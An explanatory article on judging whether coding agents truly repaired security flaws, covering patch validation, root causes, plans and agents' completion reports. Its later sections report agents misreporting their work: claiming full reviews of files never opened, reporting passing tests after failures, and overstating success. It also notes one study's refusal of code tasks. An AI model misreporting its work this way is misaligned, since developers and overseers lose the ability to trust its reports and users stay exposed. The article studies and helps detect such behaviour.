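# How to judge whether a coding agent actually fixed a security flaw

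## What counts as fixing a flaw, and what evidence can be offered for it?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository over many steps. Developers now use these agents to repair security flaws. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a defect that lets someone make software do something it should forbid, such as showing one customer another customer's invoice or crashing a server with a malformed file. The agent proposes a patch, which is a code change meant to remove the flaw, and someone must then decide whether the flaw is gone. These decisions are accumulating because automated tools find flaws faster than developers can sort through them, as Wang, Basque and colleagues point out in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026).

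A report of a flaw often comes with a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers the flaw in the unrepaired code. Most projects also have regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works. When maintainers repair a flaw, they often add new tests with the fix. Researchers can use these maintainer tests to score agents on old flaws, but they don't exist yet when a flaw is new.

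The judge is the person or model that gives the verdict of "resolved" or "not resolved". A validator is a checker, separate from the agent that made the patch, that tests only one stated claim against the code or its execution. A judge can err by accepting a patch that leaves the flaw in place (a false acceptance) or rejecting one that fixes it (a false rejection).

### An invented example: the document portal

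In an invented example, a company runs a document portal where users upload files. The server has a download route and a view route, which shows the file in the browser. Both fetch the document by its number through the same lookup function, and nothing checks whether the user is allowed to see it. Any user can therefore open any file by changing the number in the address. A security researcher reports this with a PoC, a script that logs in as Bob and downloads a contract that belongs to Alice.

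The company gives the report to a coding agent, which writes a plan with the line "add ownership checks". Its patch adds a check to the download route that refuses anyone who does not own the document. The agent does not change the view route, so Bob can still read Alice's contract in his browser. The PoC now fails, every regression test passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the flaw.

### Three conditions for a repair

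In their computer security survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025) say an effective security patch must fix the given vulnerability, introduce no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserve the program's original functionality. A verdict of resolved should mean that the delivered code meets all three conditions and closes every known path to the flaw. The portal patch fails because the view route is still open. A sound diagnosis does not count as a fix, and neither does a good patch that the agent tried out and then reverted.

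A small mistake in a fix can add a new flaw. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a Linux kernel flaw that let a network device with illegal characters in its name crash the whole system. A developer added a check on the name using a function that returns zero or a positive number on success, but treated only zero as success. The repaired kernel therefore rejected most valid device names, which was a new denial of service. A later patch fixed this by changing one comparison.

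A patch can also block the attack by breaking the feature. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, a smart card library. The flawed function converts a name to a number and uses it as a position in an array, without checking that the array is long enough. The developers' patch adds the missing upper bound. An incorrect candidate patch instead reverses the check for success, so the function exits whenever it reads a name successfully. This prevents the dangerous array access, but it also prevents the function from doing its job. The candidate still compiles, stops the PoC and passes the project's tests, because no test checks that a valid name leads to a new file.

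A requirement to preserve behaviour must still allow a patch to change more than the program's response to the PoC. Sarker and Lahiri use the flawed program as the reference and expect the patched program to behave the same on any input that the flawed one handled without crashing. They found that developers' own patches sometimes break this rule on purpose. In another OpenSC repair, the developers' patch made a function return an error where the old code had carried on without crashing. They therefore treat a difference in behaviour as a reason for a developer to look at the patch, not as proof that it is bad.

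In the portal, the old program is an even worse guide to correct behaviour, because the repair is meant to make some requests fail that used to succeed, and no crash shows which ones. Somebody has to write down who may open what. The repair system in *EviRepair* (2026) does something similar before it writes any patch. It lists the inputs that the patch must block and the behaviours that it must keep, turns the list into checks with expected outcomes, and approves a patch only if every outcome matches. The checks help only to the extent that the list is correct, and a list drawn up from the PoC alone would cover downloads but miss views.

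### Plausible patches and correct patches

A patch is correct if it meets the three conditions, and plausible if it has passed whatever checks someone ran on it. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual checks as compiling the patched program, trying to reproduce the vulnerability, and running the project's tests. A patch that removes a critical function can pass all of these checks if the tests aren't thorough.

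*MemRepair* (2026) states the working test formally. Let $P$ be the original program, $P'$ the patched one, $T$ the set of regression tests and $\tau$ the PoC, which the original program fails. The patch has to satisfy

$$\forall t \in T:\; P(t)=\text{pass} \Rightarrow P'(t)=\text{pass}, \qquad P'(\tau)=\text{pass}.$$

The formula requires that every test that passed before still passes and that the PoC no longer triggers the flaw. This is much weaker than the three conditions, and the portal patch fully satisfies it. The formula checks a single input, $\tau$, whereas removing the flaw means closing every path to it. It checks behaviour only through $T$, a finite list of tests written for other reasons, rather than everything the program is meant to do. It detects a new flaw only if that flaw makes an old test fail.

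Repairing ordinary bugs poses a similar problem, but it is worse for security flaws. Li and colleagues observe that ordinary program repair usually starts from a set of tests that describe the right behaviour, whereas vulnerability repair typically starts from one exploit. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same observation in another survey titled *SoK*.

The meaning of "plausible" also varies between studies. Hu and colleagues use it for a patch that has passed some security validation, possibly with only a few test cases. Sarker and Lahiri define it relative to the set of harmless inputs on which they compared the old and new programs. Wang and colleagues call a patch plausible only if it also survives twelve hours of fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly mutates the PoC to look for inputs that still cause a crash. Their raters still judged 57 of 305 plausible patches to be treating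 the symptom. A claim that an agent produced a plausible patch therefore means little unless the reader knows which checks the patch passed. According to Kim and colleagues, the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for autonomous security systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used automatic checks and also reviewed the submitted patches by hand after the competition.

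Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, sorted 170 patches that passed the functional checks but still contained a security flaw. In 48.2% the agent left out a security control that the task required, in 21.2% it added a defence that was too weak, and in 30.6% it introduced a new vulnerability. In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the shell call, and the patch passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the proportions may well differ for current ones. Still, nearly a third of the failures were new flaws, which is a reason to check for them separately.

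### Root cause and symptom

A program often crashes in a different place from the defect that caused the crash. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish the lines where a vulnerability resides from the lines a developer has to change to fix it. Wang and colleagues use a related idea to grade patches. A root-cause fix repairs the underlying defect, while a symptom fix prevents or reduces the crash but leaves the defect in place. The most common symptom fix in their data is a guard at the crash site, which is a condition the agent adds just before the line where the program crashed.

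Their example from libsndfile, a library for reading audio files, shows the difference. A file's header gives the size of each block of data, and the decoding loop assumes that this size, not counting a short preamble, is a whole multiple of four bytes per channel. When a malformed file breaks that assumption, the loop runs past the end of its buffer. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, worked out the right condition in its reasoning, but its patch put bounds checks inside the loop. Kumushi, the agent that Wang and colleagues built, changed the code that reads the header so that the library rejects the malformed file before decoding starts.

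In mruby, a small interpreter for the Ruby language, the two agents' roles were reversed. The interpreter crashed when it tried to read beyond the end of a table with one entry. The mistake was in the compiler, which had earlier replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after setting the target of a jump. The jump then landed in the middle of an instruction, and the interpreter read a piece of data as a command. Kumushi added a check of the table position just before the read. The crash report alone gave little reason to look at the compiler, but Codex wrote a tool to display the compiled instructions, noticed that they had shifted by one byte, and added the missing condition in the compiler.

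A guard can be an adequate repair. Wang and colleagues define a symptom fix as one that leaves related paths *potentially* vulnerable, and some guards do stop every route to the damage. The judge has to find out whether another route remains. In the portal, the crudest patch would refuse only the document number that the PoC requests. The agent's patch is better because it protects all downloads. Putting the check in the lookup function that both routes share would fix the root cause. Separate checks in both routes would be less elegant, and a route added later would start out unprotected, but they would close every path that exists today, so a judge should accept them.

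The overlooked view route has many real counterparts. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel*, a 2025 paper, gives three common reasons why fixes fell short: the surface of the crash misled the developer, the developer overlooked similar modules, or the fix introduced a new error. Qi and colleagues add that vulnerability reports often identify only one attack path, so developers patch that one first and discover the others later. In one kernel flaw, three functions in the same file leaked uninitialised memory to users, and developers needed three patches to add the same line to each.

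### Five kinds of evidence

A judge can rarely observe directly that a flaw is gone, so the judge has to rely on statements about the code, results of running it, and the code itself. The table orders five kinds of evidence from furthest from the delivered code to closest.

| Evidence | What one observes directly | What one has to infer | In the portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | What the agent wrote before editing | That the agent carried it out, everywhere it was needed | "Add ownership checks" fits one check as well as two |
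| The agent's report | What the agent wrote after editing | That the account matches the code | The agent reports a fix while the view route is open |
| Test results | How the patched program behaved on certain inputs | How it behaves on all other inputs | Bob's download fails; no test has Bob request a view |
| A reading of the code | The text of the patch and of the code around it | How that text behaves when it runs, and that the reader missed no path | A reader who opens the view route finds no check |
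| Attempts to exploit the patched program | Whether certain attacks succeed | That attacks nobody tried would fail too | Bob requests the view and gets the contract |

Plans and reports are the weakest evidence of a fix because they can stay the same while the code changes. If someone deletes the download check from the portal, the plan still includes "add ownership checks". A judge can use them mainly to work out what to look for.

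Tests, including a replay of the original PoC, do run the code, but they were written without this patch in mind. If the PoC still works, the patch has failed, but if it no longer works, that shows only that one path to the flaw is closed. Wang and colleagues call such checks "complete but not sound", meaning roughly that a patch can pass all of them and still leave the flaw reachable by another path. The same limit applies to Sarker and Lahiri's comparison of old and new behaviour, where one input can prove that the programs differ, but agreement on a thousand inputs doesn't prove that they agree on the rest.

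A reviewer who reads the code can check paths that no test exercises. *SecProbe* (2026) adds such a review to its exploit tests. Two ratings, each from 0 to 100, assess whether a patch addresses the root cause, covers the affected functions and execution paths, and keeps the required behaviour. If the ratings differ by more than 20 points, a security expert decides. The review supplements the official scores, which still come from the tests. Wang and colleagues report that reading takes about 16 minutes per patch, and what it finds depends on what the reader knows. The faulty check on Linux device names looks reasonable to anyone who does not know what the function returns, though a single run with a valid name would expose it. Reading is more useful for the open view route, which the tests do not detect but a reader would easily notice in the right file.

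Attempts to exploit the patched program come closest, because the attacker can study the patch and target what it missed. How close they come depends on the effort. Twelve hours of fuzzing tests inputs similar to the original PoC, but it would not help with the portal, where Bob's request for a view doesn't cause a crash. A check's name can also be misleading. The "exploitability assessment" of Bai and colleagues is a score that a program computes by matching patterns in the code, such as user input occurring together with a dangerous call, without attempting an attack. They sensibly used the score to pick candidates for manual review, but it belongs with the evidence from reading the code.

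### How often developers' own fixes fail

An agent's patch should not be judged only by comparing it with the one the project's developers eventually wrote, because the developers' patch may itself be defective. Li and colleagues report that about 12% of security patches are defective, 7% because they do not fully fix the vulnerability and 5% because they introduce new ones. The figure originally comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) and covers only patches written by human developers.

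Li and Paxson collected fixes for 3,094 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in open-source projects and looked for those with more than one commit (a recorded change to the code). After they excluded cases where all the commits came within 24 hours, 440 vulnerabilities remained, or 14.2% of the total. They read 50 of these, chosen at random. The first fix was incomplete in 26 cases (52%) and what they call regressive in 17 (34%). Applying these rates to the 14.2% gives estimates that about 7% of all the vulnerabilities had an incomplete first fix and about 5% had a regressive one.

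Adding the percentages to get 12% counts four of the 50 cases twice, because those fixes were both incomplete and regressive. Counting them once gives an estimate of about 11%. A "regressive" fix introduced new errors that needed a later commit, but those errors were not necessarily security flaws. The sample is also small, so sampling error alone could put the share of incomplete fixes anywhere from roughly 5% to 9%. However, Li and Paxson expect the true rates to be higher, because their method could find a bad fix only if somebody later corrected it and mentioned the link between the two commits.

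Qi and colleagues found lower figures in a much larger and newer count. Of 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches up to May 2025, they classed 641 (about 2.6%) as having had an incomplete fix and 119 (about 0.5%) as having had a fix that introduced a bug. Much of the gap is probably due to where the researchers looked for patches. Qi and colleagues counted only those listed in the US National Vulnerability Database, whereas Li and Paxson also searched the projects' own histories, which nearly doubled the share of vulnerabilities with several commits in their data, from 11.5% to 22%. Both figures are better read as lower bounds than as firm rates.

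Experience does not seem to protect developers from these errors. Qi and colleagues found that in almost all the cases where a first patch introduced a new vulnerability, its author was already a highly experienced contributor, typically a founder or core developer. Some of the mistakes are subtle. One repair to a Linux file system put a maximum on a count that the kernel reads from disk, in the right place and for the right reason. But the code stored the count as a number that could be negative, so a very large value could turn negative and pass the check. The complete fix came 18 days later.

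For this reason, the raters in Wang and colleagues used the developers' patch as a reference, not as ground truth. In *SecProbe*, a patch that works differently from the reference can still score well if it meets the same security requirements. Maintainer tests warrant the same caution, since developers who overlooked the view route while writing the fix are unlikely to have written a test for it.

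## What does a good plan or a correct review finding show about the code?

A plan describes a repair that an agent intends to make, and a review finding describes a flaw that somebody should fix. Either can be correct while the code stays vulnerable, because an agent or a developer still has to make the edits.

### Between the plan and the code

The portal agent carried out its plan on only one of the two routes, but the repair could also have failed in other ways. A narrower plan, such as "check ownership before a download", would have left out the view route, so an agent could have followed it perfectly without removing the flaw. An agent can also skip a planned step altogether. When several agents share the work, one can reject another's correct finding.

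Protecting only some of the paths appears to be especially common. In *SecProbe*, agents secured only some of the affected functions or paths in 96 of 253 unsuccessful repair attempts (37.9%). They targeted the wrong cause or the wrong code in another 58 (22.9%), and missed a rule of the application, such as who may perform an operation, in 52 (20.6%). The agents had to find the flaws themselves, so wrong diagnoses were probably more frequent than they would be if the agents were given a PoC.

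*ContraFix* (2026) describes a patch of the first kind. Several functions updated the same table and relied on the same rule about its contents, but the patch enforced the rule only in the function the PoC reached. The paper suggests that once a repair system works out the missing condition, it should search for every other function that updates the same fields.

An agent can find the exact line to change and still fail to fix the bug. Wang and colleagues ran the repair agent PatchAgent ten times on each bug and studied the 24 bugs it never fixed. In nine of them, the agent looked at the right line early on but then edited something else. In six more, it stayed at the right line, but its patches either failed to compile or failed to stop the crash. A judge who gave credit for locating the flaw would have given the agent credit on 15 of these 24 bugs.

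Nothing forces an agent to carry out its plan, either. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix ordinary software bugs. The standard instructions set out four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch it, and validate the patch. The researchers scored how closely each run followed its plan as

$$C = (c \cdot o \cdot f)^{1/3},$$

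where $c$ is the share of planned phases that took place, $o$ is the share that took place in the right order, and $f$ drops below 1 if the agent did things outside the plan. One agent went straight from reading the code to patching it and then submitted. That gives $c = o = 2/4$ and $f = 1$, so $C \approx 0.63$, and the patch didn't resolve the bug.

The score covers the phases of the work but not the content of the edits. An agent that wrote a test for downloads, patched the download route and ran the test again would score a perfect 1 even if it left the view route vulnerable. For one of the four models, GPT-5 mini, the unsuccessful runs followed the plan slightly more closely than the successful ones. The difference could be chance, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: the model tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy bugs and follow the plan on hard ones.

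### Six document portals

Datadog's *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026) describes an experiment with an application very like the invented portal. An engineer at Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, asked three models (Sonnet 5, Composer 2.5 and GPT 5.5) to build a small document portal where users log in, upload files, search and comment. Each model built it once in default mode, where it starts coding straight away, and once in plan mode, where it proposes a plan and waits for approval. All six builds started from the same prompt, and whenever a planning agent offered a choice, the engineer took the option it recommended.

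In all six applications, any logged-in user could open any other user's documents. The models were able to write an ownership check, since in at least two of the applications the code for deleting a document had one. They left it off the routes for viewing and downloading.

The engineer reread the prompt and found no statement that documents were private to their owners. Questions in the planning sessions had covered database libraries and front-end frameworks, but not who may see a document. The rule was therefore missing before planning began, and planning did not add it. Datadog concludes that models appear unable to work out such rules unless someone writes them down. One prompt is limited evidence for that conclusion, and the checks on deletion suggest that the models did work out part of the rule. The code also may not have been wrong, because some companies want every employee to be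 able to read every file.

In its planned application, Sonnet 5 built a security control but did not apply it everywhere. Its task list included a separate security hardening pass, and the finished code contained protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request to the portal. But the agent attached this protection only to the routes that manage login sessions, not to those that change documents and user accounts. Anyone who checked the plan against a list of the portal's defences would have marked this protection as present.

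Datadog's account of the version the same model wrote without a plan is inconsistent. One passage describes forgery protection on every route that changes data, but a later comparison describes that protection as absent. If the first passage is right, the version written without a plan was better protected than the one written with a plan.

The other pairs gave mixed results. With GPT 5.5, planning removed a serious exposure, in which the server could include working password-reset tokens in its responses, but introduced several subtler flaws. With Composer 2.5, a static analyser, which searches code for known bad patterns, gave 29 warnings for the unplanned version and 2 for the planned one. Yet the planned version also had what Datadog rates as the worst flaw of the experiment. If nobody sets a secret key for signing login tokens, the application uses a key written in its own source code,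 and an attacker who knows that key can log in as an administrator. The static analyser gave no warnings for Sonnet 5's planned application, which let every user read every document.

Datadog found "no meaningful correlation" between plan mode and more secure code. The experiment ran each combination of model and mode only once, and the same model can produce quite different applications from the same prompt, so it could have detected only a very large effect. Sonnet 5, one of the tested models, also reviewed its own code and the other models'. The review normally listed only eight findings per application, which makes the totals hard to compare. The engineer always accepted the recommended option, so the experiment provides little evidence about plans that a security-minded person has read and corrected. The missing ownership check turned up six times out of six, which makes it firmer evidence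 than any of the comparisons between modes.

### A correct finding that changed nothing

Contrast Security's *Contaminated by Design* describes a repair that failed even later in the process. Contrast, which sells application security tools, tested a group of agents on code with a known server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make the server send requests the attacker chooses. Several agents reviewed the code, a coordinator assessed their findings, and an implementer was supposed to make the repairs.

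All three security reviewers flagged the flaw as critical and each described a concrete attack, but the implementer didn't fix it. Contrast read the coordinator's reasoning and found that the coordinator had called the flaw "intentional per the spec and per the research purpose of the repository". The agents were working in a directory called "vulnfactory", the name of Contrast's internal research project on flaws that agents create. The coordinator had taken the name as a sign that the flaw was there on purpose. After Contrast renamed the directory "work" to hide the experiment's purpose, the agents applied the reviewers' findings in later runs.

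This is a vendor's account of one run, and Contrast doesn't say how many later runs there were. The coordinator cited the specification as well as the research purpose, so the directory name may not have been the only cause. Even so, the case shows that three reviews can earn full marks while the server still sends the attacker's requests.

### What plans contribute

Plans can still improve the code. When Liu and colleagues removed the standard plan from the instructions, all four models resolved fewer bugs. The loss was small for the two models that tended to work through similar phases anyway and large for the other two. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate for all four.

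But a poor plan can do harm. Liu and colleagues report that agents did worse with a phase removed from the plan than with no plan. Part of that effect has little to do with planning, because without the reproduction phase one model, DeepSeek-R1, produced malformed commands in 349 cases and often stopped early. But they also found bugs that agents fixed only without the standard plan. In the cases they inspected, the agent followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug first, wrote an incorrect test, and then spent the run trying to pass it.

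The specific weakness a plan names may matter more than whether there is a plan at all. According to *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a general request for secure code substantially improved all six commercial models in one comparison, but such requests remain unreliable because they don't identify the weakness a particular task is prone to. The paper's system therefore predicts the likely types of weakness and gives them to the model before it writes any code. For the portal, this would mean replacing "add ownership checks" with something like "any user can fetch any document by changing its number, through either the download or the view route". A plan like that gives the agent a better chance of fixing the flaw, and the judge can learn from it which two routes to inspect.

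### Finding the stage that failed

A plan can also help locate a failure afterwards. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 Python and Java projects. The benchmark separately scores whether the agent recovered requirements that the request left unstated, whether it planned the right changes, and whether its code passed the tests. In one task, the request was to stop imports of tab-separated files from stripping spaces. The unstated requirement was that imports of comma-separated files keep working as before.

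To score planning, the researchers had a language model draft a reference plan for each task from the developers' discussion, patch and tests. They kept a step only if a coding agent that followed it produced code equivalent to the matching part of the developers' patch, and two of them then reviewed every plan. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the record of each agent's run and decided whether the agent had covered each point in the reference plan. It accepted different files or a different order of steps if they did the same job. It agreed with human raters on 96% of a sample of 50 decisions. The score covers everything the agent did during the run, even if the agent never wrote a formal plan.

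The table gives the average results for the three agents, each of which ran with the same six models.

| Agent | Where to edit | How to change the code | Constraints and validation | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

OpenCode covered the least of the reference plans and resolved the most tasks, although its lead over Claude Code is negligible. Plan coverage would therefore have been a poor predictor of which agent delivered working code. OpenCode may record less of its reasoning, or the reference plans may include points that a working patch doesn't need. For all three agents, coverage was lowest for constraints and validation, where a plan for a security repair would have to state who may do what and how to check it.

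The agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled each failed run with the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong, and its labels matched those of the human raters in 46 of 50 sampled cases. In 46.7% of all runs, the agent first went wrong on the requirements or the plan, more often the requirements. In about 22% of runs, nearly a third of the failures, the agent went wrong only when it wrote the code or failed for another reason, such as running out of time. In many of those runs, a judge who looked only at the requirements and the plan would have found few faults.

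This breakdown can help teams choose different remedies for agents with similar results. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex resolved 40.5% of tasks and Claude Code resolved 39.3%. But Claude Code failed on requirements in 40.5% of its runs, compared with 26.4% for Codex. Codex failed in implementation or verification in 23.9% of its runs, compared with 7.4% for Claude Code. A team using Claude Code would benefit from spelling out its requirements, while a team using Codex would get more from checking the code. The breakdown does not prove what caused each failure, since Zhou and colleagues assigned stages only to failed runs, and some successful runs may have missed requirements too. None of the tasks was chosen for being a security repair.

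### What "if addressed" measures

Some evaluations score a review without using a patch. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested review agents on real vulnerabilities from Airbnb, where both authors work. Each agent examined the code without being told whether anything was wrong with it. GPT-5.5 then compared the agent's findings with the internal ticket describing the known vulnerability, and judged whether a developer who acted on the findings would have substantially mitigated it. The possible answers were yes, no and unknown.

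The discovery rate is the share of yes answers. On 40 code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability, GPT-5.5 reached 52.5% and Sonnet 4.6 reached 32.5%. On 49 repositories that already contained a vulnerability, GPT-5.5 reached 61.2% and Sonnet 4.6 reached 71.4%. With so few cases, neither gap between the two models is statistically significant.

The criterion suits review agents, because their job is to find flaws and someone else writes the patch. But a rate of 71.4% does not mean that 71.4% of the vulnerabilities would have been fixed, because findings are judged on the assumption that somebody acts on them well. Contrast's three reviewers would presumably have met the criterion, yet the flaw stayed in the code. A finding may also include a wrong fix, which can mislead whoever writes the patch.

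The word "addressed" is also ambiguous. Suppose a reviewer of the portal reports that the download route does not check ownership. One developer might protect only that route, while another might protect both routes. The judge has to assume one of these responses, and a generous judge will assume the developer would protect both.

The criterion can also be too strict. In one case the ticket described an endpoint (an address at which the server answers requests) that disclosed private messages. Sonnet 4.6 reported eight problems, covering missing authorisation checks on five related endpoints in the same service, but the judge counted this as a miss because the endpoint in the ticket was not among them. The rate measures how many known flaws an agent rediscovers, so reporting other real flaws or false alarms does not change it. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also acknowledge that they ran each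 test only once, that GPT-5.5 judged its own findings as well as its rivals', and that they had not checked its verdicts against human ones at scale.

When the researchers assembled the 49 repositories, however, they used a check that comes closer to judging a repair. They had a model look for the known vulnerability in the code just before and just after the developers' fix, and kept a case only if the model detected it before the fix but not after. The result still depends on how well the model analyzes code, but the second check examines the code the developers delivered.

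## How often do agents' reports of finished work match what they did?

When a coding agent finishes a repair, it usually writes a short report of what it did, and a busy developer may read nothing else. The portal agent might write, "I read every file in the server, ran the tests and fixed the flaw." That sentence contains three claims, and a judge needs a different record to check each one.

### Actions, scope and outcomes

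When an agent reports "I ran the tests", its log shows whether it did and with what result, because the log records every command the agent ran and the output. For a claim about a code change, such as "I added a check to the download route", the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the original and delivered code, is better evidence than the log because the agent may have made the edit and later undone it.

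To check a claim about the scope of the work, such as "I read every file", a judge needs both the log and a list of the files. The log can refute a claim about the outcome, such as "The flaw is fixed", for instance if the last replay of the PoC still succeeded, but supporting that claim requires running the delivered code.

An action claim can also be true but out of date. If an agent runs the tests, makes one more edit and then reports that the tests passed, they passed on a different version of the code from the one it delivered. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) therefore accepts an agent's claim to have verified its work only if a relevant check ran after the last change to the source. Without that check, the claim is unsupported even if the patch works. In about a quarter of the 893 episodes of everyday use that *Soei* (2026) covers, agents edited code and handed back control without checking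 it. An earlier version of the study's classifier put the share at 42%, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as a check.

Some agents also misreport checks they did run. In *AgentLens* (2026), Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues had language models review the full records of 32 sessions with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The reviewing models flagged unreliable validation or reporting in seven sessions, including final reports that tests passed when the log showed failed checks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, and a second reading confirmed 13 of 15 suspected over-claims.

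### Reviews that left files unopened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents' claims about the scope of their work. They gave agents five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on 519 documents. The files for each task fit within every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In the prompts, the researchers asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews and did not pressure them to claim success.

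The researchers planted one to four defects in each task. One defect in the payments service resembles the portal's flaw. A route that posts a batch of entries checks the caller's permission for only the first account.

A program used the transcripts to work out which files each agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if the output of the agent's tools contained at least one line unique to that file. This test is generous because one line out of hundreds is enough, and because it also counts files read by the agent's subagents (helper agents to which it delegates work). Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's report with the list of unopened files and judged whether the agent had falsely claimed a full review, left the gap unmentioned, or disclosed it. The judge gave the same answer all eight times for 91% of the incomplete reviews, which shows that it was consistent but not that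 it was right.

The table gives the results for eight proprietary models, which ran in their makers' own tools, and four open-weight models, which ran in Claude Code. The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Opened every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
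| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
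| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Each model completed 100 runs except Gemini, which refused the three code tasks and completed 40. Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those 774 runs they falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the unopened files, so about 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. When Grok-4.6 left files unopened, it seldom claimed a full review but usually failed to mention them, while Opus 5 always either disclosed them or falsely claimed a full review.

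In one run on the payments service, Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them. It found three of the four planted defects. The one it missed, a running balance that ignores whether an entry is a debit or a credit, was in an unopened file. In another run on the same task, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, and it had never opened 85 of them. The judge recorded this as an unmentioned gap, although a hurried reader could easily think the agent had reviewed every module.

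Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed even more, at 77%, but Smyth and colleagues point out that many of these disclosures came from the proof task, whose defects were harder to spot. Reading the relevant code made the clearest difference. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tools' output, and 2% of the time otherwise. Developers can learn from a disclosed gap that files still need checking, though the disclosure doesn't improve the review itself.

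In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the share of defects found from 50% to 70%. It also made incomplete reviews rarer, but agents misreported 94% of them, compared with 81% when subagents were prohibited. Misleading reports still fell overall, from 276 to 183 in 600 runs.

These rates come from long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly against Claude Opus. An agent's report on a one-file patch may well be more accurate. But fixing a security flaw requires this kind of reading whenever the agent has to search a repository for other paths to the flaw.

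### Real work with overstated results

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from ordinary development work, one per session. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a collection from developers who chose to log their work with agents in public repositories. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records up to that point, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

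The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57. A claim without support can still be true, so 37.2% is not necessarily the share of reports that contained a falsehood. The researchers also left claims unresolved when the evidence was missing, so the count may omit some unfaithful ones.

Yang and colleagues analysed a separate set of 339 claims to find out what goes wrong. Users had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong. Some claims belong to more than one category.

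| Category | Share of claims | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent calls the work complete when a required part is missing |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent gives a wrong count or a wrong check result |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presents a guess about the cause as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent credits a result to the wrong version of the code |

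Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when the agent had acted, or what the action had changed. Much more often, the agent had done real work but claimed a broader outcome than the work established. In one session, the agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the program that would load it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent told the user the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. The way Yang and colleagues chose these cases probably exaggerates this difference, since users are more likely to notice a plugin that hangs than a command the agent never ran.

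Another of their cases is much like the portal. A user wanted a page to offer a dropdown list of domains. The agent updated one form, the build passed, and it reported that all the changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still had plain text fields. In a third session, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version and the server was still running the old code. If this happened with a security fix, users would remain exposed even if the patch were perfect.

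### Detecting unsupported claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra and their categories to check a report one claim at a time. It compares each claim with the log up to the time of the report, then gives a verdict with supporting evidence. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, it caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of those it flagged were unfaithful.

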